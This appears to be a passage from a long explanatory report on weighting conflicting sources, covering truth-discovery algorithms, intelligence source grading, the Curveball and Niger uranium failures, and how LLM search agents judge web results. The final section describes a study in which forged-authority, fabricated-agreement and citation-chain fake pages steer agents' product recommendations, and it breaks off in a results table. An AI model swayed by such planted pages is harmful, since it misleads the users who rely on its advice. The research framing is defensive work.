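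TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2008, applied a simpler version to websites. It scores an answer by the chance that at least one site supporting it is right (Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille, *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, 2014). If two sites that are each 80% reliable agree, the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so their answer scores 96%. But if two other sites that are each 80% reliable agree on a contradictory answer, that answer also scores 96%. The calculation also treats sites that copy each other as independent, which TruthFinder tries to correct by shrinking every score by the same factor.

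### False claims and omissions

Some sources leave out true facts but rarely state false ones. Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, describe three websites that list the cast of a Harry Potter film. IMDb lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint. Netflix lists only Radcliffe. The third, an unreliable site, lists Radcliffe, Watson and Johnny Depp, who wasn't in the film. Grint and Depp each appear on only one site, so no voting threshold can accept one and reject the other.

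Their Latent Truth Model estimates two numbers for each source: its sensitivity, the share of true facts that it lists, and its specificity, the share of false ones that it leaves out. Suppose the model has arrived at these figures:

| | Chance of listing a real cast member | Chance of listing a given false one |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 95% | 2% |
| Netflix | 35% | 1% |
| Bad site | 65% | 30% |

IMDb lists Grint and the other two leave him out, which multiplies the odds that he was in the film by

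$$\frac{0.95}{0.02} \times \frac{0.65}{0.99} \times \frac{0.35}{0.70} \approx 16$$

The same calculation for Depp divides his odds by about 14, mostly because IMDb rarely omits anyone. Similarly, if a death register misses many deaths but seldom lists a living person, an insurer's agent should take an entry seriously and treat a missing entry as weak evidence that the person is alive.

Zhao and colleagues tested the model on 100 books and 100 films whose authors and directors they had checked by hand. It correctly classified 99.5% of the claims about authors, compared with 88.0% for voting. For claims about directors, the model scored 89.2% and voting scored 82.1%. TruthFinder accepted every claim in both tests, including the false ones.

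### How much a vote should weigh

A question may have one true answer and $n$ equally likely false ones. A source with accuracy $A$ gives the true answer with probability $A$ and any particular false answer with probability $(1-A)/n$. The ratio of these two numbers is the strength of its evidence. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, take the logarithm, so that the weights of independent sources can be added:

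$$w = \ln\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

| Accuracy | Weight with ten false answers | Weight on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.90 | 4.60 |
| 90% | 4.50 | 2.20 |
| 70% | 3.15 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 2.30 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.64 | −2.94 |

With ten possible false answers, two agreeing sources that are each right 50% of the time have a combined weight of 4.61, slightly more than one source that is right 90% of the time. This is because two poor sources would seldom land on the same wrong answer by chance. If they contradict the 90% source, their answer has a 50% probability of being true, the 90% source's answer has 45%, and the nine answers that neither side gave share the other 5%. On a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, the two 50% sources add nothing.

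The two poor sources outweigh the 90% source only if they are independent. To allow for copying, Dong and colleagues multiply a source's weight by the probability that it found the answer itself. If copiers copy 80% of their entries, a 6% chance that one of the two poor sources copies the other is enough for the 90% source to outweigh them.

### Detecting copies by hand

False stories can spread widely through copying. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

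Dong and colleagues use a small table of where five computer scientists work to show how to detect copying. Source A is right about all five. D and E copy from C, and E adds a mistake of its own.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin (wrong) |
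| Bernstein | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA | BEA (wrong) |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington | Washington (wrong) |

The majority is wrong about three of the five. To find out why, take any two sources and compare how likely their entries would be if they were independent and if one copied the other. Assume that sources make errors 20% of the time, that each question has ten possible false answers and that a copier copies 80% of its entries:

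| On one question, the two sources | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | 64% | 76.8% | × 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | × 40 |
| Give different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | ÷ 5 |

A shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer, because independent sources can be wrong in many ways and would rarely make the same mistake.

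If each pair starts with a 20% chance of copying, the starting odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. C and D share two truths and three errors, so their odds rise to 0.25 × 1.2² × 40³, or about 23,000 to 1. A and B share three truths and differ twice, so their odds fall to 0.25 × 1.2³ ÷ 5², or about 0.017 to 1, which is a probability below 2%.

This calculation used the true answers, which the algorithm doesn't have. If it took the majority's answers as true instead, C and D would appear to share five truths and no errors, and their probability of copying would be only 38%. A and B would appear to share two errors, about DeWitt and Halevy, and their probability of copying would be 95%. The algorithm would then penalise A and B, even though they didn't copy. Dong and colleagues avoid this by allowing for the possibility, in the first round, that each shared answer is either true or false.

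Once the algorithm has found the copying, C's vote counts as 1, D's as 0.2 and E's as 0.04, a total of 1.24. A and B together count as almost 2, which corrects the answers for DeWitt and Halevy. For Carey, BEA still wins with 1.24, because A and B disagree and their answers get only one vote each.

Weighting votes by accuracy corrects this last mistake. A has now given four of the five chosen answers, while B, C and D have each given three and E has given two. Under the weight formula, A's vote for UC Irvine counts as 3.69. BEA gets 2.71 from C and 0.62 from the discounted copies, a total of 3.33, so UC Irvine wins and all five answers are right. The full algorithm updates its estimates more gradually and reaches the same answers in the fourth round. By the eleventh round, it estimates the accuracy of the five sources at 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%. The true figures are 100%, 60%, 40%, 40%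 and 20%.

### Tests on stock and flight data

*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared simple voting with 15 other methods on data from real websites. It used figures on 1,000 stocks from 55 sites, collected in July 2011, and the times and gates of 1,200 flights from 38 sites, collected that December. The average site was right 86% of the time about stocks and 80% about flights. One stock site had stopped updating a month earlier and was right only 6% of the time.

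These are some of the results for one day's data:

| Method | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple voting | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Voting after removing known copies | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| TruthFinder | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| AccuFormatAttr, which scores a site separately for each type of data | 93.0% | 83.3% |
| AccuCopy, which also detects copying | 89.2% | 94.3% |

The best method beat voting by about two percentage points on stocks and eight on flights. Over the whole month, AccuCopy averaged 98.7% on flights, compared with 88.7% for voting. But 10 of the 15 methods did worse than voting on stocks, and 11 did worse on flights.

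On flights, the reason was copying. One group of four sites shared data that was only 53% accurate, and another group of five shared data that was 71% accurate. Sites in such groups agreed with one another, so most methods rated them highly and marked down sites that disagreed. On stocks, AccuCopy treated figures very close to the truth as shared errors, so it flagged likely copying between many sites that were probably independent.

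The stock scores need some caution because Li and colleagues had no independent record of the right answers. They checked the stock data against a vote among five popular financial sites, all of which were also in the test. They checked the flight data against the airlines' own websites.

An agent's designer can get much of the benefit without an elaborate algorithm. Li and colleagues found the known copies largely from visible signs, such as one site displaying another's logo or redirecting queries to it. Keeping one site from each group raised the accuracy of voting on flights to within two points of AccuCopy's. Most methods also did best with only the top five stock sites or the top nine flight sites.

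### Twelve algorithms on five datasets

Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille rewrote 12 algorithms and ran them on data about books, flights, weather, city populations and people's lives. On average, the best method for each dataset beat voting by 3.2 percentage points in precision, the share of accepted claims that were true. An agent wouldn't know in advance which method that was:

| Dataset | Voting | Best method | Worst method |
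|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 98.0% | 100% | 85.5% |
| Flights | 82.1% | 91.1% | 68.0% |
| Weather | 63.1% | 64.4% | 50.8% |
| Populations | 82.1% | 85.4% | 67.8% |
| Biographies | 70.7% | 70.9% | 70.4% |

The method with the perfect score on books also scored zero for rejecting false claims. Because it made no errors, its version of the test must have contained no false claims to reject, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The next best method scored 99.4%.

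The Latent Truth Model scored worst on books, although it had perfect precision in Zhao and colleagues' own test on a cleaned version of the same data. Zhao and colleagues configured the model for data with very few false claims, while Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille used a different setting, which may explain much of the gap. Without verified answers, an agent's designer can't tell which setting is right.

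Copy detection is also slow, because it compares every pair of sources. It was too slow or needed too much memory for the biographies, which came from 771,132 sources. An agent with 20 feeds has only 190 pairs to compare.

### When agreement misleads

A coordinated majority defeats the basic loop. If four of seven feeds give the same false answer to every question and the other three answer correctly, the first round accepts the false answers. The algorithm then rates those four feeds as 100% accurate and the other three as 0%, and further rounds change nothing. Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille simulated networks in which 80% of sources always gave false answers. When each question had few different answers, most methods had a precision of only 10% to 40%. Results improved as the number of different answers grew, because sources that choose false answers independently split their votes, but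 an attacker who controls all of those sources can make them agree.

Truth discovery also gives the most influence to sources with accurate records, even if their owners plan to lie when the stakes are high. With ten possible false answers, a feed that has been right 999 times out of 1,000 has a weight of 9.21, more than the combined weight of two honestly run feeds that are each right 90% of the time. If its owner has been waiting to lie about one large payment, the long record makes that lie more effective. Copy detection won't reveal two feeds that collude on a single lie, either. If they answer 100 earlier questions independently, each with 80% accuracy, they will disagree on about 36 of them. Each disagreement divides the odds of copying by five, and the shared lie multiplies them by only 40. Capping the weight of any one feed limits the damage but makes answers slightly worse when no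 feed is lying.

Some sources have too few questions in common to compare. In the population data, the average source made about 12 claims, and each question had only 1.04 different answers on average, which left little disagreement to learn from. A short record can also make independent sources look like copiers. Under the assumptions used for the five computer scientists, one shared error on a single question raises the probability of copying from 20% to 91%. But two independent directories might both list a company's old address because neither has been updated since the company moved. Dong and colleagues offer an extension for false answers that are unusually common, but it needs enough data to identify them.

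Even without an attacker, agreement may not be enough to identify the better source. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* illustrates the method with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of them put Barack Obama's birth in Kenya, and only source 2 has Hawaii. The survey shows voting choosing Kenya and truth discovery choosing Hawaii. But its table doesn't contain enough information to justify that:

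| Politician | Who agrees |
|---|---|
| Lincoln, Kennedy, Roosevelt | Sources 2 and 3 |
| Washington | Sources 1 and 2 |
| Obama | Sources 1 and 3 |
| Gandhi | Nobody |

Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other three times, and each agrees with source 1 once, so an algorithm that uses only agreement has no basis for ranking source 2 above source 3. One outside fact, that Washington was born in Virginia, would show that source 2 was right where source 3 was wrong.

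### What verified answers add

A small set of verified answers gives the algorithm a starting point that doesn't depend on the majority. In the example with four liars among seven feeds, suppose the agent checks ten past questions itself and finds that the liars were wrong on all ten and each honest feed was right on nine. The beta formula used for reputation scores gives each liar an estimated reliability of 1/12, or 8%, and each honest feed 10/12, or 83%. If each question has ten possible false answers, the three honest feeds have a total weight of 11.7, and the four liars have −0.4.

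Li and colleagues measured the benefit by giving each method the sites' accuracy on the checked data instead of letting it estimate them. No method did worse on either dataset, and some improved a lot:

| Method | Stocks, estimated | Stocks, measured | Flights, estimated | Flights, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthFinder | 91.1% | 92.3% | 79.3% | 95.7% |
| Invest, which spreads a site's trust over its claims | 76.4% | 92.4% | 75.4% | 94.5% |
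| AccuCopy (also told which sites copied) | 89.2% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 96.0% |

The real gain would probably be smaller, because Li and colleagues used the same checked answers to measure the sites' accuracy and to score the results. Still, the size of the change on flights suggests that the main weakness was in estimating accuracy, not in combining the answers.

The agent can estimate a source's reliability from a fairly small number of checks. For a source that is right 80% of the time, 100 randomly chosen checks usually give an estimate within about eight percentage points of the true rate, and 25 checks within about 16. The checks should cover the kind of question that the agent's payments will depend on, since a site that reports closing prices accurately may still get dividends wrong. Random checks, like secret test questions, can't expose a source that answers correctly until a large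 payment depends on its answer.

### Weighting documents for a language model

Language models that answer questions from retrieved documents face the same problem. The search step usually selects documents for relevance, and a false page can be very relevant.

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, score documents by how close they are in meaning. A program called an embedder turns each document into a point, so that similar texts end up near each other. CrEst assumes that there is an unseen true document and that the retrieved ones are scattered around it independently. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the squared distance between documents $i$ and $j$, then document $i$'s squared distance from the truth is

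$$\frac{\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk}}{2}$$

CrEst estimates how far each document is from the truth by comparing the documents with each other, and it gives a higher credibility score to those with a smaller estimated distance. For example, if the distance between two documents is the sum of their distances from the truth, and two documents are 2 apart while a third is 6 from each of them, then the first two are each 1 from the truth and the third is 5. One version of CrEst puts the scores in the model's prompt, repeats this with several embedding models and keeps the answer closest to the others. Another uses the scores to change how much attention the model gives each document.

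The prompt version raised accuracy in most of the tests, which used small models that are now well behind the best:

| Model | HotpotQA, without CrEst | HotpotQA, with CrEst | Natural Questions, without CrEst | Natural Questions, with CrEst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.0% | 50.0% | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 45.6% | 56.4% | 55.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 26.6% | 22.6% | 42.7% | 73.8% |

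On two standard sets of factual questions, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, Mistral Nemo did better with a rival method, InstructRAG, which has the model reason about each document's relevance. With InstructRAG, Mistral Nemo reached 74.0% on Natural Questions.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that CrEst can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable. It also relies on similarity in meaning, which is a poor substitute for truth. A forged page that copies a genuine report and changes only the exchange rate would be very similar in meaning to the original, and would probably score as highly. Ten reprints of one press release would also support one another. CrEst is therefore better suited to filtering out stray documents than to resisting an attacker.

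### Weighting the sources behind the documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) scores sources instead of individual documents. Its system, RA-RAG, asks a language model the same factual question once for each source, showing it only that source's documents. It discards answers that the documents don't support and groups the rest by meaning. It then runs the basic loop over many questions to estimate how often each source is right.

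To answer a new question, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote. With 1,000 simulated sources, this took about nine model calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

In the main test of dishonest sources, Hwang and colleagues created nine sources, some right 90% of the time and the others only 10%. Each had documents on 60% of the questions. RA-RAG used 200 questions to estimate reliability and another 1,400 for the test. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions:

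| Dishonest sources, out of nine | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Weighted vote with true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a system that was told which sources were honest, even when seven of the nine sources were dishonest. This is consistent with the failure of truth discovery against a dishonest majority, because the dishonest sources here didn't coordinate. Each picked its false answer at random from nine options, so two of them seldom agreed, and RA-RAG could identify the honest sources by their agreement. If all seven had given the same false answers, RA-RAG would probably have rated them as the reliable sources.

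Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real claims, using GPT-4o-mini to check each one against 20 Google News results:

| Source | Claims | Actually true | Estimated true | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% |
| A breaking-news account on X | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% |

The politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the news results may have included published verdicts on the same claims. The X account is a more realistic test for an agent, because its posts were recent and had less coverage. Labeling every post from that account true would have been right 73.8% of the time, only about six points below the method's score.

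The estimates also go out of date. RA-RAG calculates them in advance, and Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable account could suddenly spread false information if it is hacked. Until the next update, its posts would keep the high weight its real owner had earned.

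## How intelligence analysts grade sources and reports

Truth discovery needs many answers to many questions, but an intelligence analyst may have only one report, from one person, about something that will happen only once. Analysts therefore write down their judgements of the source and the report, and pass these on with the text.

Intelligence analysts usually grade sources and reports with the Admiralty code, which Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War. The officer who handles an incoming report grades its source with a letter and its content with a number.

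### The two scales

The letter mostly reflects the source's record:

| Grade | Source | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A long record of accurate reports and no doubt about honesty or competence |
| B | Usually reliable | Accurate most of the time, with minor doubts |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some accurate reports, with real doubts |
| D | Not usually reliable | Serious doubts, despite some accurate reports |
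| E | Unreliable | A history of false reports |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No record to go on |

The number reflects how likely the report is to be true, given everything else the analyst knows:

| Grade | Report | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Independent sources agree, and the report makes sense |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed, but it makes sense and fits what the analyst knows |
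| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed, but it fits some of what the analyst knows |
| 4 | Doubtful | Possible but not logical, with no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with |

F means that the analyst doesn't know how reliable the source is, and 6 means that the analyst doesn't know whether the report is true, so neither is the worst grade. The 2003 NATO standard, which the researcher Valentina Dragos quotes, describes an A source as "tried and trusted". A source that nobody has used before has no record that would show it to be reliable or unreliable. A program that converted the letters A to F into the numbers 1 to 6 would rank that source below one known to be unreliable.

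The officer is supposed to choose the letter and the number separately, so that a good source doesn't make an implausible report look better. Suppose an agent for a marine insurer needs to know when ports close, and receives three reports on different days:

1. A harbour master's notice service, accurate for years, announces a closure. The weather is calm, and tracking signals show ships docking as usual. The grade is A5.
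2. A shipping blog that often invents stories reports a closure. The port's operator and the captain of a waiting ship each confirm it from what they have seen. The grade is E1.
3. An account that opened yesterday says a crane has collapsed on the quay. The agent knows nothing about the account and has no other information about the crane. The grade is F6.

Averaging the letter and the number would give A5 and E1 the same score, although they call for opposite responses. The blog's report (E1) is very likely true, because two witnesses confirm it. The harbour master's notice (A5) suggests a typing mistake or a hijacked account, so the agent should contact the harbour master some other way before it pays anything.

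### Access, motive and custody

A source with a good record on one subject may know little about another. An accountant at a shipping company could report its debts correctly for ten years and have no idea where its ships are going. Analysts therefore ask how the source could know this fact, and whether it saw the event, read about it or heard about it from someone else.

Analysts also ask what the source wants. A defector may hope for asylum, and an informant paid for each report has a reason to keep producing them. Custody, or who handled the report before it reached the analyst, also matters. A translator can introduce a mistake, and an officer who shortens a report can cut the sentence that expressed doubt.

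Finally, an adversary may have planted the report. In the Second World War, Juan Pujol, whom the British called Garbo, used letters and radio to persuade German intelligence that he ran 27 agents, all of whom he had invented. Inventing sources in this way is a Sybil attack. Pujol and his British handlers built up his reputation with true reports, some of which arrived too late to be useful. In June 1944 he told the Germans that the Normandy landings were a diversion, and they later awarded him the Iron Cross.

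The two-character grade doesn't record a source's access or motive separately. An analyst can consider both when choosing the letter, but someone who sees only "B2" can't tell whether the analyst did.

### How officers use the scales

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes a US Army field exercise in which fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of those that did, 74% were B2, and grades this uniform do little to help a reader choose between reports. The letter and number matched in rank, such as A1 or C3, in 87% of the graded reports. Some matching is natural, because reliable sources tend to send true reports.

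In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the official answer on about 15% of the letters and 49% of the numbers. A flow chart of simple questions didn't improve their grading.

Samet studied how 37 Army captains finishing a military intelligence course interpreted the grades. For each of 100 pairs of grades, the captains chose which report was more likely to be true. They also gave each grade a probability, and repeated the tasks two weeks later. Only about a quarter treated the letter and the number as independent. The captains' estimates depended much more on the number than on the letter.

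Each captain's probabilities were fairly stable, but they varied widely between captains. This is a serious problem because the code is meant to convey one person's judgement to another. If the sender thinks "probably true" means 85% and the reader thinks it means 60%, the reader will expect 40 false reports in every 100 where the sender expected 15. When captains put numbers on the grades, they also failed in about a third of cases to give the higher probability to the report they had picked as more likely to be true.

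In an essay that the CIA has released, the analyst Sherman Kent objects to "possibly true" as the middle of the scale. Even an event with a one-in-a-million chance is possible, so the phrase is a poor way to express a middling probability.

### When the letter and number conflict

In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades, including A1, A5, E1 and E5, without any actual reports. They rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Everyone gave each rating except trustworthiness twice, which showed how consistent their answers were.

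Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings. When the two conflicted, analysts thought an E1 report slightly more likely to be accurate than an A5 report, but they called the A5 report more trustworthy. The public also found A5 more trustworthy and saw no clear difference in accuracy. Someone who asks whether a report is "trustworthy" will therefore tend to get an answer about its source, so it is better to ask whether the report is accurate. Accuracy ratings also best predicted whether people would use a report.

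The small gap in accuracy is more worrying. By definition, independent sources have confirmed an E1 report and other information contradicts an A5 report, so E1 should score much higher on accuracy. People seem to have blended the two grades instead of considering what each one meant. Analysts did little better than the public, although only 62% of them said they were familiar with the scales.

It would be natural to expect people to repeat themselves less well when the grades conflict, and Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, found exactly that. But their scoring rule favoured ratings near 0 or 100, which is where grades like E5 and A1 usually end up. Kelly and colleagues used a rule that leans the other way. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are a person's two ratings, the error is in effect

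$$\frac{|p_1-p_2|}{\min\big(\max(p_1,p_2),\; 100-\min(p_1,p_2)\big)}$$

A change from 50 to 55 gives an error of 0.1, and a change from 90 to 95 gives 0.5. Under this rule, analysts were least consistent on A1 and E5, where the two grades match, and most consistent on ratings like A3, where they differ moderately. Applying the new rule to the 2023 data also removed the earlier result. The average error was 0.30 for matching grades, 0.23 for conflicting grades and 0.20 for those in between.

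Much of each result probably came from the scoring rule used. A fairer test compares C3, where the two grades match, with A5 and E1, where they conflict, because all three tend to get middling ratings. People were slightly more consistent on C3 than on the other two, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. It is still unclear whether conflicting grades make people less consistent.

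Another pair of experiments tested whether analysts revise a judgement when they learn more about how reliable their sources are. In the first, analysts had a few pieces of intelligence and simple two-way reliability ratings. Analysts in the second had more sources and a five-point scale, and were less likely to change their minds significantly. They may have fallen back on rules of thumb because they had too much information. But the rating scale changed too, so it is unclear which change caused the difference.

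### Using a probability instead

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who both worked on the 2023 study, argued more broadly in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (2019) that such codes hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it. A rating of "B2" may be one officer's hunch, even though it looks like a measurement. Rating a source with a single letter also treats its reliability as fixed, when a source can be excellent on one subject and useless on another.

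The number also mixes truth with agreement. A correct report can get a 5 for contradicting what the agency already believes. Samet noticed the reverse case, in which several sources confirm one another by repeating the same highly improbable story. That report seems to deserve both a 1 for being confirmed and a 5 for being improbable.

Irwin and Mandel propose that analysts give a numerical probability that a report is accurate and revise it as new information comes in. They also want the people who collect reports to work more closely with analysts, and they suggest questions for analysts to ask about each report. Samet suggested a single numerical rating in 1975, so the idea has been slow to catch on. *Making Intelligence Analysis More Intelligent* (2016) describes a trial in which a Canadian unit successfully used numerical probabilities in its intelligence reports. The main obstacle was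 that analysts and managers disliked thinking in numbers.

The best argument for rating reports with numbers is that someone can check the ratings. About 80 of every 100 reports that an analyst rates as 80% likely to be true should turn out to be true. Nobody can check a rating of "possibly true" this way because it has no set percentage.

Still, replacing the code with a single number would hide the difference between A5 and E1, and between a source that makes mistakes and one that lies. Kelly and colleagues mention an alternative by Icard that separates honest, imprecise and dishonest sources, which would help an analyst decide whether to ask for a correction or look for deception.

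A numerical rating can also make it easier to count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, two independent news reports raised the probability that a bank is failing from 10% to 90%. Suppose an analyst then marks each report as 90% likely to be true because the other confirms it. An agent that treats these ratings as two separate pieces of evidence will multiply odds of 9 to 1 by 9 to 1 and get 81 to 1, or nearly 99%, without any new evidence. To avoid this, the analyst should first rate each report on its own and account for corroboration later.

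### Curveball

*Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report, examines a joint assessment that US intelligence agencies issued in October 2002. The agencies stated that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for them. In the late 1990s they had said only that Iraq could have such weapons. The commission found that the new certainty depended heavily on the mobile facilities, and that the evidence for those came mainly from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball.

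Germany's intelligence service controlled access to Curveball, a chemical engineer, and the CIA never had access to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005). The Germans passed on what he said to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001, so an analyst in Washington was reading an American account of a German account of what he had said.

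According to commission findings reproduced on the website OnTheIssues, the DIA didn't try to validate Curveball's reporting, and the commission called this a major failure. Signs of trouble appeared well before October 2002, though they suggested unstable behaviour more than dishonesty. The commission thought analysts were "unduly wedded to a source that supported their assumptions".

Analysts should have caught this when they graded the source. Nobody on the American side had checked Curveball's record, so he should have been graded F. A source may feel familiar after a hundred reports, but his grade shouldn't rise until someone has verified some of them. The analysts seem to have trusted Curveball because his story fitted what they already believed, a mistake that grading the source and the report separately is meant to prevent.

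An Iraqi exile group had introduced another defector to the DIA, and he also described mobile laboratories, which appeared to corroborate the first account. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged that he was making things up, and the DIA issued a warning in May 2002. But it didn't recall his report, and analysts used it again in the October assessment.

In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had stocks of biological weapons and the means to produce them. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, traces the claim mainly to information the CIA obtained indirectly from Curveball. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, denies he knew before the speech that some of the material came from a likely fabricator, although testimony to the commission suggested otherwise. Either way, the doubts about the source were no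 longer attached to the claim by the time Powell spoke.

Two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports. One of them had been in Iraq in 2003 and reported serious doubts about Curveball's story, and those doubts turned out to be right. In 2011 Curveball told *The Guardian* that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

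### The Niger uranium reports

The reports that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger went wrong at a different step. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry, between October 2001 and March 2002 one foreign service (Italy's, according to press accounts) gave the CIA three reports of a deal. State Department analysts doubted the story early on, partly because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's uranium. But in November 2002 a French official told the Americans that France also had information about an attempted purchase, so two allied services now seemed to agree.

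In October, a journalist had given the US embassy in Rome copies of documents about the deal. The UN's nuclear inspectors received them in February 2003 and exposed them as forgeries within weeks. A letter dated 2000 had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. In March the Americans learned that the French assessment rested on the same documents. The first service's reports turned out to depend on them too. The seemingly separate reports from two governments all came from one set of forged papers.

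The check for independent confirmation, which a report must pass to earn a 1, should have caught this. Before counting the French statement as confirmation, analysts needed to know where France had got its information. Intelligence services often refuse to say, because the answer could expose an informant. In that case the analyst should treat the second report as a possible copy and leave the grade unchanged. There were too few reports for statistical copy detection to work.

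People can allow for shared weaknesses when they know about them. In one set of experiments, participants trusted agreeing sources less once they learned that the sources had something in common, such as training at the same poor school. Analysts can't do this if each service keeps secret where its information comes from.

Britain's claim rested partly on separate sources. The Butler review, a British inquiry in 2004, accepted that British intelligence had other sources about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999 and hadn't seen the forgeries when it made its assessment. But the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. Even after analysts rule out circular reporting, a claim can still be wrong for many other reasons.

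### What an agent can copy

An agent can adopt most of the record-keeping directly, and can do some of it better than a person. For the harbour master's notice, its record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Source grade, by subject | A for port closures, from 140 notices that the agent checked later; F for anything else |
| Report grade | 5, because tracking signals show ships docking |
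| Access | The harbour master decides when the port closes |
| Motive | None known, but cargo traders could profit from a false closure |
| Custody | Harbour master's website, then a shipping data company, then the agent |
| Origin of any supporting reports | Two news sites, both quoting the same notice |
| Decisions that depend on it | One claim, payment on hold |

The two news sites add nothing here, because they have the same origin as the notice.

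The last row would have helped with the discredited defector. When the DIA decided he was unreliable, someone had to find every document that used his report, and nobody did. An agent that stores the links between reports and decisions can recalculate every affected decision as soon as a grade changes, however many sources it has. It can then stop further payments, though it can't reverse those it has already made.

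The agent should also record the probability that the report is true alongside the two grades, and later compare it with what happened. It should be more careful with grades and probabilities from other organisations. If it receives a "B2", it doesn't know what probability the sender had in mind, so it should ask for a number or estimate one from how often that sender's B2 reports have been true.

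Access and motive are harder to check. An agent can search for bets that depend on a port closure, but it probably won't discover that the harbour master owes money to a trader. It can email follow-up questions, but it can't visit the port, watch an informant answer or ask a former colleague for an opinion in private. A person with access may have to make these checks, and the agent should record who made them and when. If nobody has, the source stays at F, however many reports it has supplied.

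## How language-model agents judge sources

A language-model agent that searches the web usually has only a list of results to judge sources by, and the people who wrote the pages control most of what the list shows. An intelligence officer can also ask a colleague about a source or read its earlier reports.

### What a search agent sees

A search agent sends a query to a search service, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. Each result has an address, a title, a snippet (the short summary below the title) and often the text of the page. All of these can help the agent judge a source, but an attacker can make up any of them:

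| Cue | What it may suggest | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A known institution | Anyone can register a name that sounds official |
| Title | A study or an official guide | The page's owner writes it |
| Snippet | A fair summary of the page | It may come from a description that the owner wrote, and can make a claim that the page doesn't |
| Text | Detailed evidence from an expert | Fake credentials and references cost almost nothing to write, and a page can contain text that human visitors don't see |
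| Several results that agree | Independent confirmation | One person can publish them all |

Search results don't show who owns a site or whether the same person wrote three pages that agree. An agent can sometimes find this out by investigating further.

### Thirteen models and 44 questions

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how often fake pages change an agent's advice. Their test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each of which calls for a product or service. The agents received up to ten real Google results per search. For each attack, the researchers replaced the top one or top three results with pages promoting a chosen product. Each of 13 models answered every question once without fake pages and once under each of six kinds of attack, for a total of 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded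 if the final answer recommended the promoted product.

Three kinds of attack caused most of the harm. Forged authority used one page made to look like an institution's. Fabricated agreement used three pages that recommended the product without mentioning one another, each made to look like a different kind of source, such as a news site or a forum. In a citation chain, a review cited the fake institution's page, and a forum post cited both.

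| Model | All six attacks | Forged authority | Fabricated agreement | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
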